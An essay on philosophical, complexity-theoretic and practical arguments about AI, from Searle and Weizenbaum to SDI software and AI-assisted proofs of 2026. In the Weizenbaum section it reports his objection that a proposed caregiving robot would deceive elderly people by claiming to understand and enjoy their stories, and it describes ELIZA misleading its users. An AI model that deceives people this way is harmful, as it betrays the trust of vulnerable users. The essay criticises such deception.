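Searle (1980) asked readers of *Minds, brains, and programs* to imagine him locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and sees only squiggles, but a set of rules in English specifies which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. People outside regard the incoming squiggles as questions and the outgoing ones as answers, and the rules are so good that the answers look like a native speaker's.

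His target was strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* contrasts this with weak AI, on which computers only simulate thought and their apparent calculation is only "as-if calculation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he was also attacking functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is its causal role and not the material that plays the role. His argument has four steps:

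1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. If he does not come to understand Chinese by running the program, nothing else does either.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

Most critics attack step 3. The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand any Chinese.

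That answer assumes that whatever goes on in a man's head is part of his own mind. Suppose someone tells him a story in Chinese and then asks about the plot. He answers correctly in Chinese, but says in English that he has no idea what the story was about. One could describe him as just shuffling sounds, or as running a second mind by following the rules. His sincere report that he understands nothing fits both descriptions, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

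According to the robot reply, the program in the room understands nothing because the room cuts it off from the world. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for a hamburger would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more squiggles, and that anyone who makes this reply gives up strong AI by conceding that manipulating symbols is not enough. He was right about the concession, but it still leaves a way for a computer to understand. So does the later argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Searle himself accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine, and he thought an artificial machine with the same causal powers would also have a mind.

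Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes that a machine without understanding could behave exactly like a person who has it. If the machine's answers in Chinese were poor, the thought experiment would show only that its rules were poor. His conclusion therefore gives no reason to think that capable machines would be harmless. It also doesn't affect the proofs that nobody could control a superintelligence, because they concern what such a system would do, not whether it would understand.

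His argument therefore implies nothing about what computers will be able to do, so their successes and failures are not evidence for or against it.

### Learning human behaviour from data

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if every method of solving it needs resources that grow explosively with the size of the input. For example, if a method's running time doubles with each extra binary digit, a computer performing a billion steps a second needs about a thousandth of a second for a 20-digit input and some 40 trillion years for a 100-digit one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable in this sense. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation and that a human-like program exists, but deny that anyone could find it in a realistic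 time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She also has perfect data, consisting of as many pairs as she likes of a situation and something a person might do in it. From these she must find a program *A*, no longer than the memory she has available, that behaves at least slightly like a person. For a situation *s*, let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that a human might show. Choosing at random succeeds with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The program has to satisfy

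Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the description of the situation and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*. If 4 behaviours in 100 are human-like, *n* is 1,000 and the margin is 1/*n*, then 4.1 per cent is good enough. Dr Ingenia need not succeed every time either, as long as her chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

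To show that it is intractable, they use an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable. But if Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would mean that the labels were predictable, and repeated failure would mean that they were not. The argument then runs as follows:

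1. To build human-like AI from data is to solve AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method.
4. Therefore nobody can build human-like AI from data in a realistic time.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in step 2. Dr Ingenia's data come from human behaviour, but the data in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any process that a computer can sample quickly. A learning method might do well on human behaviour and fail on labels produced by a process such as a cryptographic scrambling function. The proof needs a method that works on all such data. If AI-by-Learning requires such a method, step 2 holds but step 1 fails, because imitating people doesn't require a learner that general. Researchers in the field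 have widely known since the 1980s that some simple functions cannot be learned from examples.

Guerzhoy also showed that the proof would rule out tasks that machines already do. Its mathematics does not refer to people, so the same argument would show that no machine could learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Networks can label photographs because photographs have structure and the design of the networks suits it. Human behaviour also has structure. A chess player, for example, makes moves that the rules allow.

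A defender of the theorem might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. When they use pen and paper, they record intermediate steps, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no proof shows AGI to be inevitable. Any repaired version of their theorem would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

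Unlike Searle, van Rooij and colleagues made observable predictions. They predicted that any system built within the next few decades would be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations, and that rigorous testing would quickly show this. They also argued that performance could not scale up to situations of real-world complexity. They applied these claims to individual abilities, including language, reasoning and problem-solving, as well as to the whole mind.

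"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" says that existing systems fail even the low standard set for Dr Ingenia, which is to do better than chance. Language models are evidence against this claim. A random string of letters is almost never an acceptable answer to a question in English, so chance is close to zero, and language models beat it by a wide margin. Their success does not contradict the theorem itself, which concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, but it suggests that everyday conversation is not among the hard cases the proof depends on.

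### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematical research is a harder test, and Dreyfus thought in 1965 that programs could do little of the more difficult research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company had written the whole result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

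A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Bernhard Riemann had suggested in 1859 that certain zeros of a function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on a single line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he had warned a dinner companion the evening before the release not to be sure that such a proof was still years away.

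Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and judged that current AI could not have done it alone. That is a fair point about this proof, but it is a weaker argument against AI mathematics in general. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s comparison of the proof with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

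Critics also cannot easily attribute the Riemann proof to a lucky choice of problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that one could earlier suspect AI of solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but that people had named this one in advance. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Landgrebe and Smith object to rising test scores on the grounds that the answers may have leaked into the training data, but this objection does not apply to new proofs, because there was no existing answer to leak. The proof does not refute their own impossibility claim, because they restrict it to open-ended, unpredictable environments, and a problem with fixed axioms is not one.

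Lucas's conclusion survives as well. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to have a proof in a formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from finding a proof that exists. A computer could in principle find it by listing every possible proof in order of length, though this would take absurdly long. The surprise of 2026 was that AI could help find such proofs in months. Penrose's claim is harder to defend. He expected computers' lack of understanding to limit what they could do, and he based his case on research mathematics. He could still say that the months of human guidance supplied the insight, but this is less convincing for results that came from one prompt.

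How the proof was checked also bears on the weak step in Lucas's argument, which requires people to know that a system is consistent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people had found several in the programs that check Lean proofs. He therefore wrote a checker, along with a proof that the checker can never accept a false proof. His proof holds "relative to set theory", as the Lean and Mathlib communities put it, so anyone who relies on it has to trust set theory. The mathematicians derived the system's soundness from another theory whose consistency they take on trust, as a machine would have to, and did not claim to see that the system was sound.

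Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that performance in reasoning and problem-solving could not scale up, and it did. They also predicted that machines would behave quite differently from people. The evidence on that point is mixed, but the Riemann proof supports them. Alpöge first gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this a joke and that the true figure is about 60,000. A human mathematician's draft on the same problem, in which readers soon found faults, is 940 pages long. But a machine does not have to resemble a mathematician to prove theorems. Even a sound theorem about the difficulty of imitating people would not limit a system that also learns from a proof checker which of its attempts succeed.

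### What a correct proof leaves open

If a machine proves a deep theorem, it refutes the claim that no machine ever will, but not the claim that the machine doesn't understand the theorem. By the standard of weak AI, Claude only acted as if it were doing mathematics when it proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet mathematicians may now use the result as an established fact.

Correctness alone doesn't demonstrate understanding. The proof checkers went through every step of the argument without an error, but hardly anyone would say that they understand number theory. Claude did more, since it helped find the proof. Searle and his critics disagree about whether finding a proof takes understanding, and the certificate from the Lean community isn't evidence for either side.

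According to Torres, the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof, and Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet say why. In the ordinary sense, understanding a proof means being able to pick out its main ideas, explain them and use them on other problems. These abilities can be tested in machines as well as in people. If a model turned the 17 million lines into an argument that students could follow, that would be good evidence that it understood the proof in this sense, but not in Searle's, because he granted that the man in the room could give excellent explanations in Chinese without understanding them.

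Van Rooij and colleagues object to scientists who treat AI systems as explanations of the human mind. This objection does not depend on their theorem or on a view about Searle. In an article from Radboud University, they compare such systems to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. Similarly, a 60,000-page proof that no mathematician would have written is poor evidence about how mathematicians think.

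## Weizenbaum and the question of what computers should not do

Penrose and Searle looked for something that no computer could have. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, saw no limit on how intelligent computers might become. But after writing a program with hardly any intelligence, he came to think that people should keep some work away from computers.

### How ELIZA worked

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held conversations in English. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a distant computer, which typed back an answer. The program looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. If it found several, it generally used the one Weizenbaum had ranked highest. Each keyword had decomposition rules, which split a sentence into parts, and reassembly rules, which built an answer from them.

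Suppose the user typed "It seems that you hate me". One rule matched sentences containing "you" followed later by "me", and split this one into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule dropped the first part and put the third into a stock phrase, so the machine typed "What makes you think I hate you". The program needed no information about hatred, and it would have treated "It seems that you owe me" in the same way.

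When a sentence contained no keyword, the program typed an empty remark or went back to something the user had said earlier. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user mentions near the start that a boyfriend insisted on the visit, and much later types only "Bullies". Because the program found no keyword there, it went back to the earlier remark and typed a question that looks insightful, about whether this had anything to do with the boyfriend.

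ELIZA's rules were in a separate script that anyone could replace, and scripts soon existed in Welsh and German. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking.

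### What its reception taught him

Weizenbaum wrote his paper on ELIZA to make the program seem less mysterious. He expected that readers who understood the procedure would move ELIZA from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. According to Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), Weizenbaum had already written in a 1962 article about a board-game program that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time.

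Many users went on treating ELIZA as a person. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* He was also shocked that therapists proposed automated therapy and that people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lecture notes from the University of St Andrews. He later wrote that even a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The habit of reading understanding into a computer's output became known as the ELIZA effect.

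Weizenbaum argued that most people have no idea how a computer works, so they can explain its feats only by comparing it with their own minds. If he was right, even a very weak program can do harm through what people believe about it.

Gonçalves objects that Weizenbaum changed Turing's question. Turing asked whether a machine could learn to converse like a person, whereas Weizenbaum scripted a simple program to see whether people would credit it with intelligence, and called the result a "striking form of Turing's test". Turing had ruled out such machines. In 1951 he said that steering a machine's education toward a form its makers had fixed beforehand would be cheating, almost on a par with hiding a man inside it. He had also noticed what was later called the ELIZA effect, writing in 1948 that playing chess against a machine felt like playing against "something alive". Gonçalves sees Weizenbaum's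 influence in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that began in the early 1990s and that a program called PC Therapist won three times in a row.

This criticism is fair to Turing, and it limits what anyone can infer from ELIZA. ELIZA followed a script, so its ability to fool people is no evidence that today's language models, which learn language from examples, are equally empty. Gonçalves does not dispute Weizenbaum's discovery about users, and considers the question of how easily computers mislead people no less important than Turing's.

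### The argument of *Computer Power and Human Reason*

Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed it and took its first main point to be that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum denied saying this in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). He had written on page 210 of the book, "I see no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle attain. McCarthy had also accused him of wanting researchers to give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum pointed to page 198, where he had called it wrong to make impossibility arguments about computers "entirely on the grounds of our present ignorance".

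These two passages separate Weizenbaum from Dreyfus, who had inferred a limit on all digital computers largely from the difficulties of the programs of 1965. Papert had called such reasoning the "unthinkable fallacy", and Weizenbaum agreed. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), he had already held that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike.

He did claim one permanent difference between computers and people, and his case against some uses of computers starts from it:

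1. Nobody can say in advance how intelligent a computer might become.
2. A computer gets its knowledge of the world through experiences that necessarily differ from a human being's.
3. In some human affairs, its intelligence will therefore always be alien to human intelligence.
4. In those affairs, a computer may reach a correct decision, but only on grounds that no human being should accept.
5. Therefore people ought not to give computers such decisions.

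Weizenbaum's examples, on page 227, are the decisions of judges and psychiatrists. He wrote that computers can make both kinds of decision and may sometimes get them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Some readers nonetheless found an impossibility argument in the book, with some justification. *Book-review complaint* (Greenberger, 1977), a letter defending the book, quotes Weizenbaum's sentence "Man faces problems no machine could possibly be made to face". The New Republic's article presents him as denying outright that human thought is entirely computable. In a draft review, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) read him as predicting that machines would never match human imagination. Lederberg thought the arguments for this were mostly repeated statements of faith, but he was persuaded by the argument that compassion and judgment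 rest on knowledge that comes from having lived as a human being and "shared love".

That argument fits page 210 better than the prophecy does. A machine might reason superbly about grief without ever having lost anyone, and it would still be alien in Weizenbaum's sense. Reading about a childhood is different from having one, but language models do complicate step 2 because they learn from what people have written about their lives.

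Step 4 is harder to defend, because a defendant might reasonably prefer a fair but alien judge to a prejudiced human one. Weizenbaum's best support for the step is his 1972 remark that once a machine decides, no human is responsible for "what the machine says", and nobody has a basis for challenging it. This is a serious objection to a court that uses its computer to avoid responsibility. But the law could meet the objection without banning the machine, by requiring a human judge to check the result, give reasons and answer for the ruling.

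### Two objections to handing over a task

Weizenbaum also argued, more cautiously, that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This is a mixed argument, and it holds only as long as computers lack wisdom. Weizenbaum might have replied that wisdom requires living a human life, but he did not say so in that sentence. Because he had put no bound on a computer's intelligence, he could not easily rule out a wise computer.

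The objection on page 227 applies even to machines that decide correctly, so improving the machines cannot answer it. To answer it, someone would have to show that people lose nothing when a machine judges or treats them, or that what they gain is worth the loss.

Weizenbaum distrusted even that kind of weighing when it crowded out moral judgment. He attacked the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of asking only which means will achieve a given end. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, from the same lecture, retells one of his examples. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam thought moral opposition was not enough, so they suggested a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Lederberg complained that a man who rejected instrumental reason in human affairs was difficult to engage on any particular policy. The complaint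 has some force, since a hospital considering a computer has to compare it with the alternatives.

### Machine psychotherapy

McCarthy agreed that computers should not do certain things, but only because nobody should do them. To refute him, Weizenbaum needed a task that is right for a person but wrong for a machine. He chose psychotherapy, which both men thought people should sometimes practise. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine that practised it successfully.

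The cautious objection clearly applied to ELIZA, which could tell a complaint about the weather from a threat of suicide only by the keywords in its script. Language models can follow a conversation, so the objection is weaker against them, though how much weaker depends on whether patients recover. Users' impressions are poor evidence of recovery, because even ELIZA's users felt heard. OpenAI's head of safety reported a similar impression in 2023, when she wrote that she had felt "heard & warm" after talking to ChatGPT about stress, and wondered whether this was what therapy was like.

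Weizenbaum's unconditional objection was that computer therapy would harm even patients who improved. He told McCarthy that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but that it harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. Surgeons who spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew may come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would teach patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of human beings would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

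The comparison with lobotomy is weaker than it looks, because a lobotomy damages the brain, whereas Weizenbaum only conjectured that treatment by machine would damage patients' view of themselves. He also wrote that he could not see how a machine could cure anyone in a reasonable sense of the word. If a treatment that damages a patient's self-image cannot count as a cure, and machine treatment always does such damage, then no trial could show that a machine had cured someone.

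In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, a revised version of his draft, Lederberg asked whether experiments could show that machine therapy works and is worth its cost. Good results would answer the cautious objection but not the unconditional one. He also asked whether ELIZA's users were confused. Many may have known that they were talking to themselves and found it useful, as they might a book. This question bears on the unconditional objection, because a woman who treats a program as a diary need not think of herself as an object. Even the secretary's request fits this reading, since people usually want to be alone when they write a diary, and ELIZA's typewriter left her words on paper for anyone to read.

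Weizenbaum's unconditional objection to machine therapy therefore needs evidence about how it affects people. Researchers could compare how patients see themselves after treatment by a program and after treatment by a person. If they found no difference, he would lose his main reason for objecting, though he could still say that the grounds on which a machine makes decisions are unacceptable in themselves.

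### McCarthy's charge and Weizenbaum's circle

McCarthy attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and told outsiders that a struggle over appointments at MIT was behind the book. Weizenbaum replied that "pinko" and "commie" had recently been used for the same purpose. Like Papert's complaint that humanists praised Dreyfus because they liked his conclusion, McCarthy's charge was about motives and did not address the argument.

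Bruce Buchanan, another computer scientist at Stanford, read the book more accurately. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes it as a book about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. In a message that September, Weizenbaum (1976) noted that McCarthy seemed unwilling to correct his own review. By January 1977, however, McCarthy accepted that Weizenbaum's point was moral and that he had set no limit on the problems computers might solve, except those that required understanding people.

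McCarthy was right that Weizenbaum was not alone. Loeb's *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* (2021) uses Weizenbaum's letters to the critic of technology Lewis Mumford to argue that he belonged to a community of critics and was no "lone Jeremiah", although he found the role lonely. According to Berry, Mumford read Weizenbaum's whole book before publication. Berry also traces the contrast in its subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had written that policymakers "did not judge; they calculated".

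Mumford and Arendt worried about a society that treats every question as a technical one. Neither their worry nor Weizenbaum's unconditional objection depends on how good the technology is. Weizenbaum's objection has also exposed him to the charge of nostalgia. The historian Sarasin (2022) finds the book backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory. Weizenbaum had answered a similar charge from McCarthy by saying that history cannot be reversed, and that pointing out the harm a technology does is different from calling for a return to the past.

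### Machines that listen

Weizenbaum gave automatic speech recognition, which the Defense Department was funding, as his example of an application that people ought to avoid. According to the University of St Andrews' *And finally …*, he warned that such a system might be too expensive even for a large hospital, that the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and that it could monitor telephones. McCarthy accused him of claiming that the department supported the research to listen to telephone calls.

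Weizenbaum replied that he had made two separate claims. The first was that the sponsor saw the project as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield". The second, his own opinion, was that governments and other large organisations would use the technology for snooping once they had it. He cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency intercepted virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages and used computers to sort them. He thought telephone calls escaped only because computers could not yet follow speech.

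This harm can occur only if the machine works, yet Lederberg noticed that Weizenbaum also denied that such machines were feasible. He complained that Weizenbaum alternated throughout the book between belittling AI and fearing its abuse. The two positions are consistent if the doubt is about the near future and the fear is about a later one. Still, a reader who shared the doubt had less reason to act on the warning. The doubt no longer holds, since phones now transcribe speech routinely, and this advance has removed the technical obstacle that Weizenbaum thought was protecting telephone calls. Automatic transcription has also spared office workers much of the typing up of other people's words, a benefit that Lederberg expected.

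### The geriatric robot

In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which urged the United States to match a Japanese project to build intelligent computers. They described a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed old people and never tire of hearing their stories. Reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books that October, Weizenbaum objected that the robot's makers would have programmed it to lie, because it would tell people that it understood their stories and enjoyed them.

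Feigenbaum and McCorduck also mentioned English studies in which many patients were more candid with a computer terminal than with a doctor, who they felt disapproved of them. Weizenbaum asked why nobody tried to find out what was wrong with the doctors or their working conditions. This objection is more practical than the one about self-image. Even a machine that patients prefer may do harm if it lets a hospital ignore why they prefer it.

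In the same review he called the Japanese project's prospects for anything like full success very dim, if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He also wrote, more generally, that the ambition of matching the whole range of the human mind was "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". This wider claim is hard to reconcile with page 210, and a record of failed predictions is the kind of evidence he had warned against on page 198. He did hint at a reason of principle, that some human truths cannot be put into words. But computers learned to recognise faces from examples, even though nobody had put into words how people do it.

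In December the magazine printed an exchange between Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum. Feigenbaum and McCorduck said that the robot was an obvious send-up and that Weizenbaum had missed the joke. He answered that perhaps he was more "optimistic" than they were. The joke did not reassure him, because he thought that engineers could and would build even the machines the two had invented in jest, and that such machines would fit naturally into the world the rest of the book described.

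## Harm from systems that fail and from systems that discriminate

Weizenbaum's deepest objection to machine judges and therapists applied even to machines that made no mistakes. In 1985 he also argued against a military computer system for a plainer reason, which was that nobody could trust it to work. The campaign against that system used a mixed argument with three premises:

1. The system cannot do its task reliably.
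2. People will trust it with the task anyway.
3. Its failures will hurt people.

If all three are true, people should not use the system for that task, at least until it improves. The argument does not depend on a theory of the mind, and tests or records can often show whether a system is reliable. But the argument doesn't cover a system that does what its designers intended and still treats some people unjustly, so critics of risk scores and face recognition have needed other arguments for such cases.

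### Software that nobody could test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, followed. Its sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, would have to find Soviet missiles, tell warheads from decoys and destroy the warheads within about half an hour, with computers running most of the battle.

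David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, was paid $1,000 a day to serve on the panel that advised on the computing. He resigned in June 1985. He told a reporter that he would stake his professional reputation on the research failing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. He had no general objection to weapons work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

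Parnas (1985) gave his reasons in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He started with how software differs from older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer what happens between them. In software, a tiny change in the input can send a program down a path that nobody has tested, and a large program has too many paths to test them all. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, and keep repairing a program after people have started to use it. Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

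Missile defence did not allow such repairs. The programmers could not know exactly what the software had to do, because that depended on weapons and decoys that the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack. A realistic test would have required a nuclear war, and once a war began nobody would have time to fix the software. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) reconstructs the argument this way for teaching, with the conclusion that it was impossible to build software that anyone could confidently expect to work the first time. As a standard, Parnas suggested the confidence drivers have that their car will start when they turn the key.

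Some officials hoped that artificial intelligence would solve the problem. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said that no human programmer could write the software and that AI systems would have to write and debug it, according to a contributor to *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an early electronic newsletter (Neumann 1985). Parnas replied that the AI of the day mostly meant rules of thumb collected from experts. The rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and researchers added a new rule whenever an old one failed. He trusted the resulting programs even less than ordinary badly organised ones. He also pointed out that some of the tasks had no experts to copy, since nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

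He also rejected mathematical proof as a solution. The programs that researchers had proved correct were under 500 lines long, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which nobody had in this case. The objection about length is now much weaker, since computers can check millions of lines of formal argument, as the Riemann proof showed. The objection about specification still holds, because a program proved to meet a specification that misdescribed the enemy would still leave cities undefended.

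### The campaign and the replies

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes an early disagreement within the group over whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, favoured the technical argument, which became the group's public position. In 1984, Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated. They concluded that such systems should not make decisions where a failure could be devastating. CPSR also circulated Parnas's essays, although he did not share all its objections to military computing.

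John McCarthy, who had attacked Weizenbaum's book nine years earlier, also attacked this campaign. In a draft statement, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex program from being reliable. He argued that engineers could test the software in simulations harsher than a real war and prove parts of it correct. He cited as a precedent AT&T's electronic telephone switching program, which he said had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

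Parnas answered that McCarthy was criticising something he had not read. According to the exchange in Neumann's newsletter, Parnas had never said that nobody could write and debug the program, only the "much weaker and safer" claim that nobody could *know* that it was debugged. This is an impossibility claim about human knowledge, and McCarthy's reply does not refute it. Even if the program were flawless, its owners could not know this, so they would have no good reason to stake a country's safety on it.

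The telephone example also turned out to be a poor one. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, studied the question for about two years, with Parnas among its outside advisers. Its report *SDI* (1988) describes long-distance telephone software as a system that became dependable only after long use and many changes. The office saw a significant probability of "catastrophic failure", which it defined as the loss of 90 per cent or more of the system's performance, the first time anyone used the defence in a real war. SDI officials replied that the military had deployed earlier systems, such as the Minuteman missile, without complete testing.

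Martin Moore, a software analyst, had made a similar point from his own work. He had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. A full test would have meant blowing up a missile for the purpose, yet he considered the risk of failure acceptably low. His example shows that people sometimes trust software they cannot fully test, and with reason, though his software did not have to work against an opponent trying to deceive it.

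The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, concluded in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central coordination. The group argued that many loosely connected parts, each able to fight on its own, would be simpler to write, and that testers could learn something about the whole system by testing a few parts. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen defended this view against Parnas and Weizenbaum in a debate at MIT in 1985. Bowyer summarizes the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". This is a little unfair to Seitz, since a modular design does make testing easier, although testers would still not know what the enemy will do.

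The force of Parnas's argument depended on what the defence was for. Reagan's speech suggested a shield that people could trust to protect them, and an unknown chance of total failure would rule that out. McCarthy wrote that a deterrent doesn't need to be perfect. When the computer scientist Jim Horning visited the panel in August 1985, he heard the opinion that the system did not have to work at all if it was a credible deterrent. Cohen and Seitz later said in *Star Wars Software* that proposing national policy had not been their job. Parnas had shown that Americans should not trust the shield, but not that the project was useless if its aim was only to make Soviet planners less certain.

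McCarthy suspected that the critics had gone looking for arguments because they disliked American defence policy. Some critics did object on both technical and political grounds. A petition at Berkeley, reproduced in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise". Parnas's career makes McCarthy's charge unlikely in his case, and even if it were true, the programme would still lack a specification. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the United States never built the system.

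Horning also expected that designers who had to sacrifice something would sacrifice reliability, because buyers can see it less easily than other properties before a system goes into use. This observation applies far beyond missiles.

### Products that do not work

CPSR soon applied the same argument to police records. In the late 1980s it opposed an expansion of the FBI's national crime database, partly to protect privacy and partly because the data were so unreliable that innocent people might come up as matches. The FBI dropped the plan, and Finn and DuPont credit CPSR, relying on the group's own president. Unlike a government that trusts a faulty missile defence, the people who trusted the database were not the ones its errors could hurt.

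Raji and colleagues' 2022 paper, which describes Michigan's fraud programme, is largely about systems that fail. A tenant-screening company wrongly reported that Davone Jackson had an arrest record, and he lost his chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. A face recognition trial by New York's transit authority reportedly had an error rate of 100 per cent, but the authority went ahead with the programme.

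To find out how such products fail, Raji and colleagues took a database of more than 800 AI controversies, compiled by journalists and others, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted these cases by cause to make their catalogue of failures. Because the researchers selected only failures, the cases show how many ways products can fail but not how often they do. The paper's opening claim that deployed systems "often" do not work therefore rests on examples and other people's studies.

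They mainly criticise what they call the functionality assumption. They argue that critics and regulators worry about whether a product is fair, explainable or open to misuse, and forget to ask whether it works. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, commonly check the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. They rarely check whether the software picks better workers, so a program that chose applicants at random would usually pass.

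Asking first whether a product works can avoid disputes about how to weigh its benefits against its harms, because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh. The idea has also reached official documents such as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprints the researchers' classification of failures and warns that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

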